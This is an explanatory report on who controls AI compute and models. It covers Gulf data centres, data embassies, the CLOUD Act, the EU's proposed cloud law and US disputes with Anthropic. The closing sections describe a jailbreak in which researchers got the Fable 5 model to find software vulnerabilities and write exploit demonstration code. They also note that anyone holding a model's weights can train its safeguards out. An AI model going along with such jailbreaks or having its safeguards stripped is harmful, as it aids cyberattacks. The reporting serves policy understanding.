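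### Who could stop the Abu Dhabi campus

| Lever | Holder | What the holder can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and electricity | The UAE | Send in police, cut the power, forbid the removal of chips | Without power the UAE loses the compute too |
| Ownership of the chips | The buyer, such as G42 or Microsoft | Sell them or, with permission, move them | Emirati police can reach them first |
| Operation | At Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle | Stop jobs, close accounts, wipe machines | Staff on the site must obey Emirati law |
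| Software updates and spare parts | Nvidia and the server makers, under American law | Stop supplying them | Installed software keeps running |
| Export licence | BIS | Block further chips | It cannot recover chips by itself |
| Model weights | The developer | Delete them or withhold the decryption keys | A copy that someone has already made survives |

If the UAE seized a data hall with 35,000 American-owned GB300s, it would in theory have enough computing power to repeat DeepSeek V3's final training run in less than two days. It would probably not get the American developer's weights, unless police arrived without warning and extracted them from a running machine. But it could use the chips to run open-weight models for its own ministries and companies.

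The chips would keep working for years. Nvidia denies that it builds kill switches into them. American cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years. Even if every hardware fault destroyed a chip, a data centre with the fault rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run would still have almost two thirds of its chips after three years. However, a broken pump or network switch can stop a whole rack, and without deliveries the UAE would have to strip some racks to repair others.

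The hall would lose importance much faster. If chip sales keep growing at their recent pace, suppliers will be shipping more than 15 times as much compute per quarter after three years. The seized chips might therefore be useful for training leading models for a year or two, and for running ordinary models for several years after that.

In return the UAE would give up the rest of the campus. The 35,000 chips are less than 2 per cent of what its 5 gigawatts could run. Washington could also freeze Emirati investments in the United States, which BIS values at more than $1 trillion. The economist Raymond Vernon argued in 1971 that a host state's bargaining position improves once a foreign company has sunk its money into a mine or an oil field. This effect is weaker for chips, which lose value so quickly that the host needs the supplier again within a few years. The host would depend less on the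 supplier if Huawei could replace Nvidia, or if deliveries to the Gulf slowed so much that the host had little left to lose.

### Data embassies

A foreign government or company that keeps its data in the Gulf may want a legal promise that the host will not interfere with the data. A data embassy is a data centre in one country that operates, by agreement, under another country's law. Estonia signed the first such agreement, with Luxembourg, in 2017. It keeps copies of its core government databases there, and Luxembourg's officials cannot enter the data embassy without Estonian approval.

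Saudi Arabia wants to host such centres on a much larger scale. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, which the Saudi communications regulator published for consultation in April 2025, provides for three kinds:

- A private hub is for a foreign government's own use.
- An extended hub lets a foreign operator host data and services under foreign law. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the foreign government would have to guarantee the operator's compliance, and that both private and extended hubs need a bilateral agreement.
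- A virtual hub belongs to a service provider, which can choose another country's law for the content its customers store in Saudi Arabia.

Saudi Arabia could end an arrangement, but the law firm Reed Smith notes that the hub's privileges would then continue for an agreed period or for up to 120 days. Four months is enough to copy data abroad and delete weights, though it may not be enough to find another site for a large cluster.

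A data embassy agreement binds the host and the guest state, but American export controls apply to a chip whatever law governs the data on it. The host also still supplies the electricity, so the foreign user would not fully control the machines. Some analysts therefore overestimated data embassies in 2025 when they thought the law would also help Saudi Arabia get restricted chips because the foreign user would be in control.

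The law does not seem to be in force. *The Data Sovereignty Paradox*, a blog post from Across Africa News, described it in June 2026 as a draft still under review. The Emiratis have been discussing the opposite arrangement, in which a Gulf state would keep backups of its own systems abroad. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla, told EnterpriseAM that it is "a big ask" for another country to host sensitive work it can't see.

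Bahrain already has a law of this type, which since 2018 has allowed foreign customers' data in Bahraini data centres to remain under the law of the customers' home country. In 2026 Iranian drones endangered such data.

### The Iranian strikes

On 2 March 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, said that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the UAE and that another had landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Banks and other customers lost services. AWS divides each region into zones so that one can fail without the others, but in April a second zone in Bahrain went down and took the whole region offline.

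Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that in September AWS gave up on restoring data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. Most customers had moved or had backups. The damaged sites were part of Amazon's general cloud, not the new AI campus, but the UAE responded by reconsidering the campus's design. It is looking at dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

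Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said the sites supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities" (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, *In the Line of Fire*, 2026). RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* adds that such attacks harm America's Gulf allies and use up their air-defence missiles. The digital-rights group SMEX cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces also struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Guards.

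### What the law of war allows

The law of armed conflict binds both sides, whoever started the war, and lets them attack only military objectives. According to ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), a building such as a data centre meets that test only if its use or purpose makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Even then, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive, and the attacker must take precautions to limit it. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the 1977 treaty that contains the test, but states widely accept the test as customary law.

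Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. This doesn't make every building they own a lawful target, because the legal test applies to each site separately, and The Intercept (2026) reports that it isn't publicly known whether the sites Iran hit did military work. An attacker would also have to explain the military advantage of destroying a site. If armed forces can switch their work to another region within minutes, losing one site may hardly affect them, while a local bank that stored its records only there would lose them all. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) describes the Iranian strikes as likely war crimes. It would be easier to justify attacking a data hall that trains models for a military, since few other places could take over the work.

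Seizing a data centre takes troops on the ground, which Iran did not have in the UAE or Bahrain. The main rules are in the Hague Regulations of 1907. During fighting, an army may seize enemy property only if the necessities of war imperatively demand it. An occupying army has wider powers, which depend on who owns the property:

- It may take movable state property that is useful for military operations.
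- It may not confiscate private property, but it may requisition goods and services for its own needs, in proportion to the country's resources, and must pay or give a receipt.
- It may seize privately owned equipment for transmitting news, but must return it and pay compensation when peace comes.

Microsoft's chips in Abu Dhabi would be private property. G42's are harder to classify because the company has state backing. The drafters of the 1907 Hague Regulations were thinking of telegraphs, so the rule on transmitting news fits a data centre's routers and cables better than its AI chips. An occupier could requisition computing time, but it could not make Emirati engineers take part in operations against their own country. None of the regulations was written for a soldier who copies a file of weights and leaves the original in place.

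A government at war can also requisition foreign-owned property on its own territory, if it pays for it. In 1917 the United States took over ships that American yards were building for Norwegian owners. Arbitrators in The Hague held in 1922 that it had in effect taken the owners' contracts too, and awarded Norway about $12 million. By that precedent, if the UAE requisitioned an American data hall in a future war, it might owe compensation for chips on order as well as for those already installed. A temporary requisition of computing time, for air defence for example, seems more likely than a permanent seizure because it would do much less damage to the UAE's relationship with Washington.

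### Whether the chips should be there

Supporters of the Gulf projects say the region has the electricity and land that American developers need quickly. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, adds that Gulf sites can serve regions that data centres in the United States cannot reach. Supporters also argue that the projects keep the Gulf on American technology. Huawei makes too few chips to take over the market now, so this argument is about the 2030s.

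Critics of China worry that chips or computing time will end up in Chinese hands. BIS replies that its officer in the UAE works with the authorities to prevent diversion. A large campus is also fairly easy to inspect, because inspectors can check that the chips are in the racks and that the electricity bill matches the number of chips. Renting out computing time is harder to monitor, and the new American limits on it depend heavily on truthful customer records.

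The war has strengthened the objection that the sites are exposed, though Soliman points out that Ukraine has built computing infrastructure under constant attack. Security consultants estimate that fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million a site, and that advanced security adds up to 5 per cent of construction costs. These measures stop intruders but not cruise missiles. Spreading chips across several sites works better for running models than for training them, because training needs many chips close together. Developers can keep copies of weights and data elsewhere, so the Gulf looks reasonable for serving users but risky for a training run that only one site can handle.

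Another objection concerns the Trump family's business ties to Tahnoon. Days before the inauguration in January 2025, investors led by Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. MGX later used the company's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants the commerce secretary to testify about the July rule, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The White House denies any conflict of interest. The UAE's help in the war is a plausible separate reason for the July rule, but not for the May 2025 agreement, which came before that help.

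The worry in the Gulf is dependence on Washington. EnterpriseAM argues that the UAE also has leverage over Washington. Microsoft and the investment firm Silver Lake own shares in G42 and have influence in Washington, and Emirati money has gone into Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. But the US government could freeze those investments because they are in the United States.

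## American cloud companies in Europe

American companies run much of the computing that European governments and businesses depend on. According to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three companies from outside the EU control over 70 per cent of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has stayed there.

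The United States has more power over American cloud companies' data centres in Europe than over a Malaysian operator's data centres in Johor, because it can give orders directly to the companies that run them. How much control this gives it depends on what American law lets it order and whether European law can stop the companies from obeying.

### The study of 775 data centres

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how often an American company runs a data centre outside the United States. They asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects". They checked its sources (news articles, government announcements and industry reports) by hand, and searched manually where it found nothing clear. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries,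 worth $360 billion.

They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, and gave it the nationality of its headquarters. They started from a list of well-known companies that they assumed to be operators, then reviewed each case. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of the total value. Among projects said to involve AI, the American share of the value was 56 per cent. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5 per cent of the total value, and those operated by domestic companies in other countries made up 11 per cent.

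Richardson and colleagues found no operator for the remaining 36 per cent, perhaps because many of the projects were still plans. Excluding that 36 per cent raises the American share to about 75 per cent.

The figures have other weaknesses. Investment is only a rough proxy for computing power, and some countries, especially China, hide their projects. Asking about "sovereign" projects may have favoured those with government backing. The list of American operators includes Equinix, which mostly rents out space to customers who bring their own servers. Equinix can cut their power but can't normally read their files, so "operating" a data centre covers different degrees of control. The study covers the whole world outside the United States and gives no separate figure for Europe.

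Richardson and colleagues estimate that Washington may have a legal claim on about 76 per cent of the world's compute. This includes the 54 per cent of world capacity inside the United States and 48 per cent of the capacity elsewhere. They call the estimate initial and warn that a legal claim is not the same as control.

### From Microsoft's emails in Ireland to the CLOUD Act

In December 2013, a judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. It argued that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. The US government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States.

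An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016 because the warrant rested on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that did not clearly apply abroad. The government appealed to the Supreme Court, but Congress made the case moot in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act).

The CLOUD Act requires a provider of communication or remote computing services to disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored. American courts generally find that a company controls data if it has the legal right to obtain them, and some also accept the practical ability to obtain them. A parent company often has both the right and the ability to obtain the files of a European subsidiary that it owns outright. A University of Cologne opinion for the German interior ministry concluded that the Act covers data in EU data centres,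 according to *Cloud*, an article in a German trade magazine.

Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) describes this as a duty of companies incorporated in the United States. This description is slightly too narrow, because an American court can also apply the Act to a European provider that does enough business in the United States.

To get the contents of an account, investigators normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause to believe that the data contain evidence of a crime. The provider then has 14 days to object under the Act. It must reasonably believe two things:

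- The customer is not an American and does not live in the United States.
- Disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a state that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States.

The judge can then cancel or narrow the order after weighing, among other things, both countries' interests, the penalties the provider might face abroad and whether investigators could get the data another way.

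Britain's agreement with the United States took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. The agreements let British and Australian police send orders directly to American providers instead of going through the US Justice Department. The EU opened talks in 2019. Without an agreement, a provider challenging an American order for data held in Frankfurt has to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which American judges may defer to foreign law but don't have to. Under the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign order alone does not justify sending personal data abroad, so the provider may have to break one law or the other.

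In June 2025 Microsoft's legal director in France told a senator under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He added that no such transfer had ever happened.

### Whether the Act covers model weights

The CLOUD Act is a law about evidence. It could cover a customer's model weights, since they are a file the customer has given a provider to store or process. A prosecutor investigating the theft of a model might, for example, get a warrant for a copy, but the warrant would not entitle the government to run the model for its own purposes. If the customer alone has the encryption key, the provider can hand over only scrambled data, although weights normally have to be decrypted while the model runs. The Act's disclosure rule doesn't apply to a developer's own weights on its own machines, because they are not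 customer data. A prosecutor would need an ordinary search warrant or subpoena for those.

The Act does not give anyone the power to switch off a service, delete a model or stop a training run. The US government would have to use other laws, such as those on sanctions and export controls, to do these things.

### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The sanctions barred American companies from serving him. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Tech Times writes that Microsoft cancelled the account. European politicians have cited the case as proof that the US government can switch off services in Europe.

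Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. It remains unclear whether Microsoft closed the account or the court did so to protect everyone else's. Either way, an American order against one man ended his use of the service in the Netherlands without any official needing physical access to a server.

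The case does not show that Washington could cut off a whole institution. A case in India is better evidence of that, although the sanctions involved were European. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. India had not sanctioned the company. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

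European law can sometimes forbid a company to obey such orders. The EU's blocking statute of 1996 bars European companies from complying with certain American sanctions. In *Bank Melli Iran* (2021), the European Court of Justice applied it to a German telecoms company that had cancelled an Iranian bank's contracts. The court held that the company could not cancel the contracts to comply with American sanctions unless keeping them would do it disproportionate harm. But the statute covers only the American laws that the EU has listed, and the sanctions against the ICC were not listed when Khan lost his account.

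### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission began with its own purchases, inviting bids in 2025 for cloud services under eight sovereignty criteria. In April 2026 it chose four consortia of mostly European providers. In July 2026 it opened a call for AI gigafactories (very large data centres for advanced AI) and hopes the call will mobilise €20 billion, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026).

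The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission published on 3 June 2026, would go much further. It drew more attention nine days later, when a leading American AI model was suddenly suspended, as Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* notes. The proposal would sort cloud services for public bodies into four assurance levels. The shares in the table are the Commission's expectations, as reported in *Cloud*.

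| Level | Main requirements | Expected share of public data | Could an American company qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company, equipment and data in the EU | 70 per cent | Yes |
| 2 | Staff in the EU too, and safeguards against foreign access and shutdown | 20 per cent | Perhaps |
| 3 | No foreign control, and staff with EU citizenship | 9 per cent | Only if the Commission makes an exception for its country |
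| 4 | No foreign control of the company or of its software | 1 per cent | No |

Every public body would need at least level 1. Activities that help preserve public order, in fields such as energy, health and policing, would need level 2, 3 or 4. Governments would have a year to assess which level each activity needs, and then up to 12 months to switch providers where necessary. They could ignore the levels if no adequate service existed or the cost was disproportionate. Because European providers are small, governments might use these exceptions often.

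The proposal defines control as the ability to exercise a decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies. It sets no fixed shareholding that counts as control. Under the European Commission's annexes to the proposal, auditors would look at every owner with 5 per cent or more, and at vetoes, board appointments, loans and long-term supply contracts.

A provider under foreign control could reach level 2 only by showing that its owner can't make it enforce foreign sanctions that EU or national law doesn't accept. This requirement addresses what happened to Khan. An American parent would find that hard to show, even though most American sanctions formally bind American companies and people but not their foreign subsidiaries.

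The Commission could recognise a foreign country, which would allow that country's companies to apply for level 3. The country must have no laws that would force a provider to disrupt a service or that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. On a plain reading, the United States fails both conditions because of its sanctions and export controls. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has said that the CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach", according to Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*.

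The levels do not cover where the hardware comes from. A data centre full of Nvidia chips could reach level 4 if the chips were in the EU. The proposal's measures to promote construction do not require European ownership either. They aim to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Mondaq's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives With New Energy Obligations* puts the cost at about €200 billion, mostly from private investors. American companies could build much of the new capacity, and the law might then increase their share of Europe's compute.

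Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, and adoption is unlikely before late 2027. The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the analysis behind the proposal a second negative opinion (*Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act*). In November 2026 Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed extending the levels to critical activities of private companies, such as banks and energy suppliers, and setting a shorter, six-month deadline for moving. They also want defence and national security at level 4, whereas the member states' draft leaves both out of the law (techUK, *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*). Their report is not yet Parliament's position (Matheson, *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act*, 2026).

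### What a "sovereign cloud" changes

American companies have responded with "sovereign cloud" offers, which come in two main forms.

In one arrangement, the American company keeps ownership but separates the European business. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026. German subsidiaries run it with staff in the EU, and Amazon says the service could keep working if cut off from the rest of the company's network. The separation changes fairly little in law, because Amazon still owns the subsidiaries and an American judge can still order Amazon to produce their data. It could matter more in practice, because staff in Seattle should not be able to fetch the files unnoticed, and the German managers could refuse on the ground that German law forbids it.

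In April 2025, Microsoft promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud services, and to keep a backup of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it lost the case. The promise would help customers most if a judge put the order on hold while the case was pending.

In the other form, a European company owns and runs the cloud and licenses American software. S3NS, which belongs to the French defence company Thales, does this with Google's technology, and Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, does it with Microsoft's. France's security certificate for such services, SecNumCloud, limits non-European shareholders to 24 per cent each and 39 per cent together. An American court would struggle to find that Google controls data held by a company that Thales runs. But Washington could still forbid Google to send updates, and without them the cloud would become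 less secure and less useful each month. The Commission accepts foreign software at level 3 if the provider has audited the security-relevant code and has a plan for replacing it, but does not accept it at level 4.

European providers want the law to exclude more of these offers, and would gain customers if it did. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* reports that 25 of their executives urged the Commission to adopt an "effective control" test like those in defence procurement.

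### The argument for staying dependent

Some critics think Europe would be worse off if it duplicated what American companies already provide. *Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, a brief from ICLE, an American law and economics institute, argues that Europe can't realistically shield the cloud and AI services it most needs from foreign law, owners and suppliers. A large provider also spreads the cost of security and software over customers worldwide, which a small national provider can't do.

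Building locally also carries risks. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or similar problems for 27 per cent of the Irish projects in their data and 25 per cent of the French and Dutch ones, compared with 12 per cent overall. They suggest that a working, powerful data centre may sometimes be worth the exposure to foreign law. techUK, which represents technology companies in Britain, warns that the negotiators' version would create more demand for European services than Europe can meet.

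Data can also be safer with foreign operators in a war. Ukraine used to require much of its government data to stay in the country. It relaxed the rule days before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and Amazon and Microsoft helped move the data abroad. A Russian missile later hit a government data centre.

Ukraine's experience is a good argument for keeping copies with an American company, but a weaker one for relying on American companies alone. Ukraine's danger came from Russia, and the United States was on its side. A European government that fears an American order needs a provider that Washington can't instruct. It needs one for only some of its data, and the Commission expects only a tenth of public data to require level 3 or 4. Duplicating that tenth would cost far less than replacing the American cloud. Europe would still depend on American chips, which Richardson and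 colleagues found in every AI project whose processors they could identify.

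## The US government's orders over Anthropic's models

The suspension of Claude Fable 5, an American model, drew attention to the European Commission's proposal in June 2026. The US Commerce Department had ordered the model's San Francisco developer, Anthropic, to keep foreigners from using it. Three months earlier the Pentagon had penalised Anthropic because it would not let the military use its models for all legal purposes. In both disputes the government tried to decide who could use a model, and for what, without taking the weights.

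### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In Anthropic's account, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers, then insisted in September that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

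The Pentagon could argue that the law already limits surveillance and weapons, but under its terms government lawyers would decide what the law allows. Anthropic's terms would let the company refuse a use that those lawyers had approved. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If those clauses are as firm as they sound, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it rejected from Anthropic. How firm they are depends largely on their exact wording and on who interprets it.

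On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

According to news reports that week, Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic lift its restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the government was contradicting itself by treating Claude both as a security risk and as essential to national security. The government went ahead with the removal instead, so no court has decided what the Act would have allowed.

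Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president:

- make a company accept and fill orders needed for national defence ahead of its other customers;
- allocate materials, services and facilities;
- demand information from companies.

President Biden used the power to demand information in 2023, when he required developers to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025.

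The Act could probably make Anthropic serve the Pentagon before anyone else, for example by reserving computing time for it. Its power to make the company hand over the weights is much less clear. The original Act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The government could still argue that it may allocate weights as "materials", which the Act defines to include some technical information. A court might answer that deciding who gets scarce supplies first is different from taking a company's most valuable secret. In *Youngstown* (1952) the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. A 1948 conscription law does let the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but Congress wrote it with factories in mind. The government would also have to compensate Anthropic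 if it took the weights.

An order to retrain the model would face further objections. The regulations under the Act let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a customer who won't meet its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that it has never supplied Claude without the two limits, and that its usage policy is one of its terms. The government could reply that it already had Claude and only wanted a clause removed. That reply is reasonable for limits in the contract, but less so for limits trained into the model, which take engineering work to remove.

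The precedents don't settle the matter. In 2020 the government used the Act to order ventilators from General Motors. The company had never made them before, but it had already started the work and didn't resist. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple, under a different law, to write software that would unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech. The FBI then got into the phone another way and dropped the case.

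A government that already had a model's weights might not need the developer's help to remove the safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, point out that anyone can train the safeguards out of a model once its weights are public. The same technique works on secret weights for whoever holds them.

### A supply-chain risk under one law but not another

On 3 March 2026 Hegseth formally found that using Claude in Pentagon systems created a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The government relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

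On 27 August a federal district court in California ruled that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith does not pose the risk that the law at issue concerns, which is that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that the court issued a permanent injunction.

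The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The majority saw "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but held that motive is irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

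Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She interpreted "manipulate" in line with the hostile acts listed beside it, and warned that under a broader reading the government could designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked. National Law Review describes a similar danger for ordinary software companies, because a supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying could also count as a risk. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls the precedent "troubling".

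The two courts can both be right about their statutes, and the Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading. The courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. The Washington majority found that it acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing Anthropic's business after the company published calls for limits on AI.

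During the Washington case, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter its government model after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. This suggests that the Pentagon had some protection against a sudden shutdown because it ran Claude on its own networks, but none against refusals that Anthropic had already trained into the model.

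Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the ban on Pentagon work stands, though other federal agencies may still use Claude.

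*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified AI workloads to other models, about seven months after the February announcement. The Pentagon was able to drop a supplier whose terms it disliked, but it never got Anthropic to provide Claude on the terms it wanted.

### The letter of 12 June

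The Commerce Department's dispute with Anthropic was about other people's use of the models. On 9 June the company had released one new model in two versions, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Bloomberg obtained a copy. Lutnick required an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the order was necessary. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

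Under American export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. The order therefore applied to a customer in Berlin, a foreign student in Boston and Anthropic's engineers on work visas. The company said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Businesses that used them through the big cloud platforms also lost access.

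Lutnick could act this fast because he used an "is-informed" letter. In such a letter, BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, tells one company that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement applies at once, without publication or public comment. BIS normally announces new controls in published rules, but it had already used is-informed letters to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China.

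The order covered people inside the United States because of the rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, a chip designer who shows controlled plans to a visiting Chinese engineer may need the same licence as one who posts them to Shanghai. The need for a licence usually depends on the country, but Lutnick's letter applied the same requirement to Britons and Canadians as to Russians.

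### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

The government's account comes from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his statements alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. Sacks said the jailbreak made it possible to operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

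Anthropic says the jailbreak was narrow. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. On 12 June it had objected that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied it to the whole industry.

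These tests come from an interested party and concern only the technique that Amazon reported, so someone might still have found a more dangerous one. But if other models could do the same things, removing Fable gave the public little protection. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with similar abilities. Hegseth also publicly celebrated the order, which made it look more like a continuation of the Pentagon dispute.

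### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent another letter, which lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which also covers the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The letter left the restriction on Fable 5 in place.

The Commerce Department dropped both restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. The company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to stop the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.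 The company promised the government early access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that created a voluntary review of new frontier models, lasting up to 30 days, and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Developers now have a strong reason to volunteer. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release its next models first to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. The government therefore gained influence over new models without seizing chips or weights.

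### Is remote use an export?

When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5 on a server in the United States, the question and answer cross the border but the weights do not. Rozenshtein considers three things the government might claim to control: the weights, the answers and the use of the model.

Export law fits the weights best, because they are technology that someone could send abroad. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only foreigners with access to the file, mainly Anthropic employees. It could deny access to some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

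A model's answers may sometimes be controlled technology too. Export law covers information needed to develop, produce or use certain items, which could include working code for a cyberattack but not a summary of a contract. A ban on all use would therefore make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

Treating use as an export contradicts the advice on remote computing that BIS had given since 2009. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), that advice also covers software used remotely, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, is further evidence that the law doesn't yet cover remote use.

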